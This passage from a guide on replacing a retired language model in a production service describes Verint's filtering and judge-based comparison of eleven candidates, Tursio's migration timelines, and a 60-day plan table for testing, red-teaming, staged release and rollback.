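Switching to another model takes the most time, so a developer who waits for the first candidate to fail may not have time to finish testing a second. At Verint, Casey and colleagues started with 11 candidates to replace Claude 3 Haiku in a service that handles 5.3 million conversations a month. They first removed two models that couldn't reliably produce the required output format. They then compared the remaining models' correct answers and "I don't know" replies with the old model's, using a judge whose errors they had measured against human grading. Finally, they checked style, speed, price and regional availability. They chose Qwen3-32B for most of the service and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite for the parts that process files.

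Their results also show how much the wording of a gate matters. The written procedure removes a model if its answers are measurably less correct than the old model's. Only Nova Micro would have failed that rule, but they also removed Nova Lite and Gemma 3 27B because the 90% intervals for the change in correct answers included negative values, so neither had clearly improved on the old model. Both would have passed a no-worse test with a 5-point margin. Verint had enough good candidates to be this strict, but a developer with only one or two left might have had to shut the service down under the same rule.

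Casey and colleagues measured the quality of answers, not resistance to attack, so a developer who follows their procedure has to add the red-team tests. These need their own time in the schedule. Tursio's first migration took a couple of months, and the company says its later procedure takes a couple of weeks. When OpenAI announced the retirement of GPT-4.5-preview, Tursio had three months to leave it. With 60 days' notice, a plan could look like this:

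| Days after the announcement | Work |
|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | Send the fixed set to the old model several times and store every response; run the quick tests on at least two candidates |
| 11 to 25 | Run the side-by-side test and the fresh attacks; review the new failures |
| 26 to 40 | Repair the instructions, or add a filter; run the second test on unused attacks |
| 41 to 50 | Release to a small share of users while a rollback is still possible |
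| 51 to 60 | Move everyone, or remove the feature |

The developer should decide by about day 40 whether to reduce the feature or close the assistant, because building a replacement page or adding staff also takes time.
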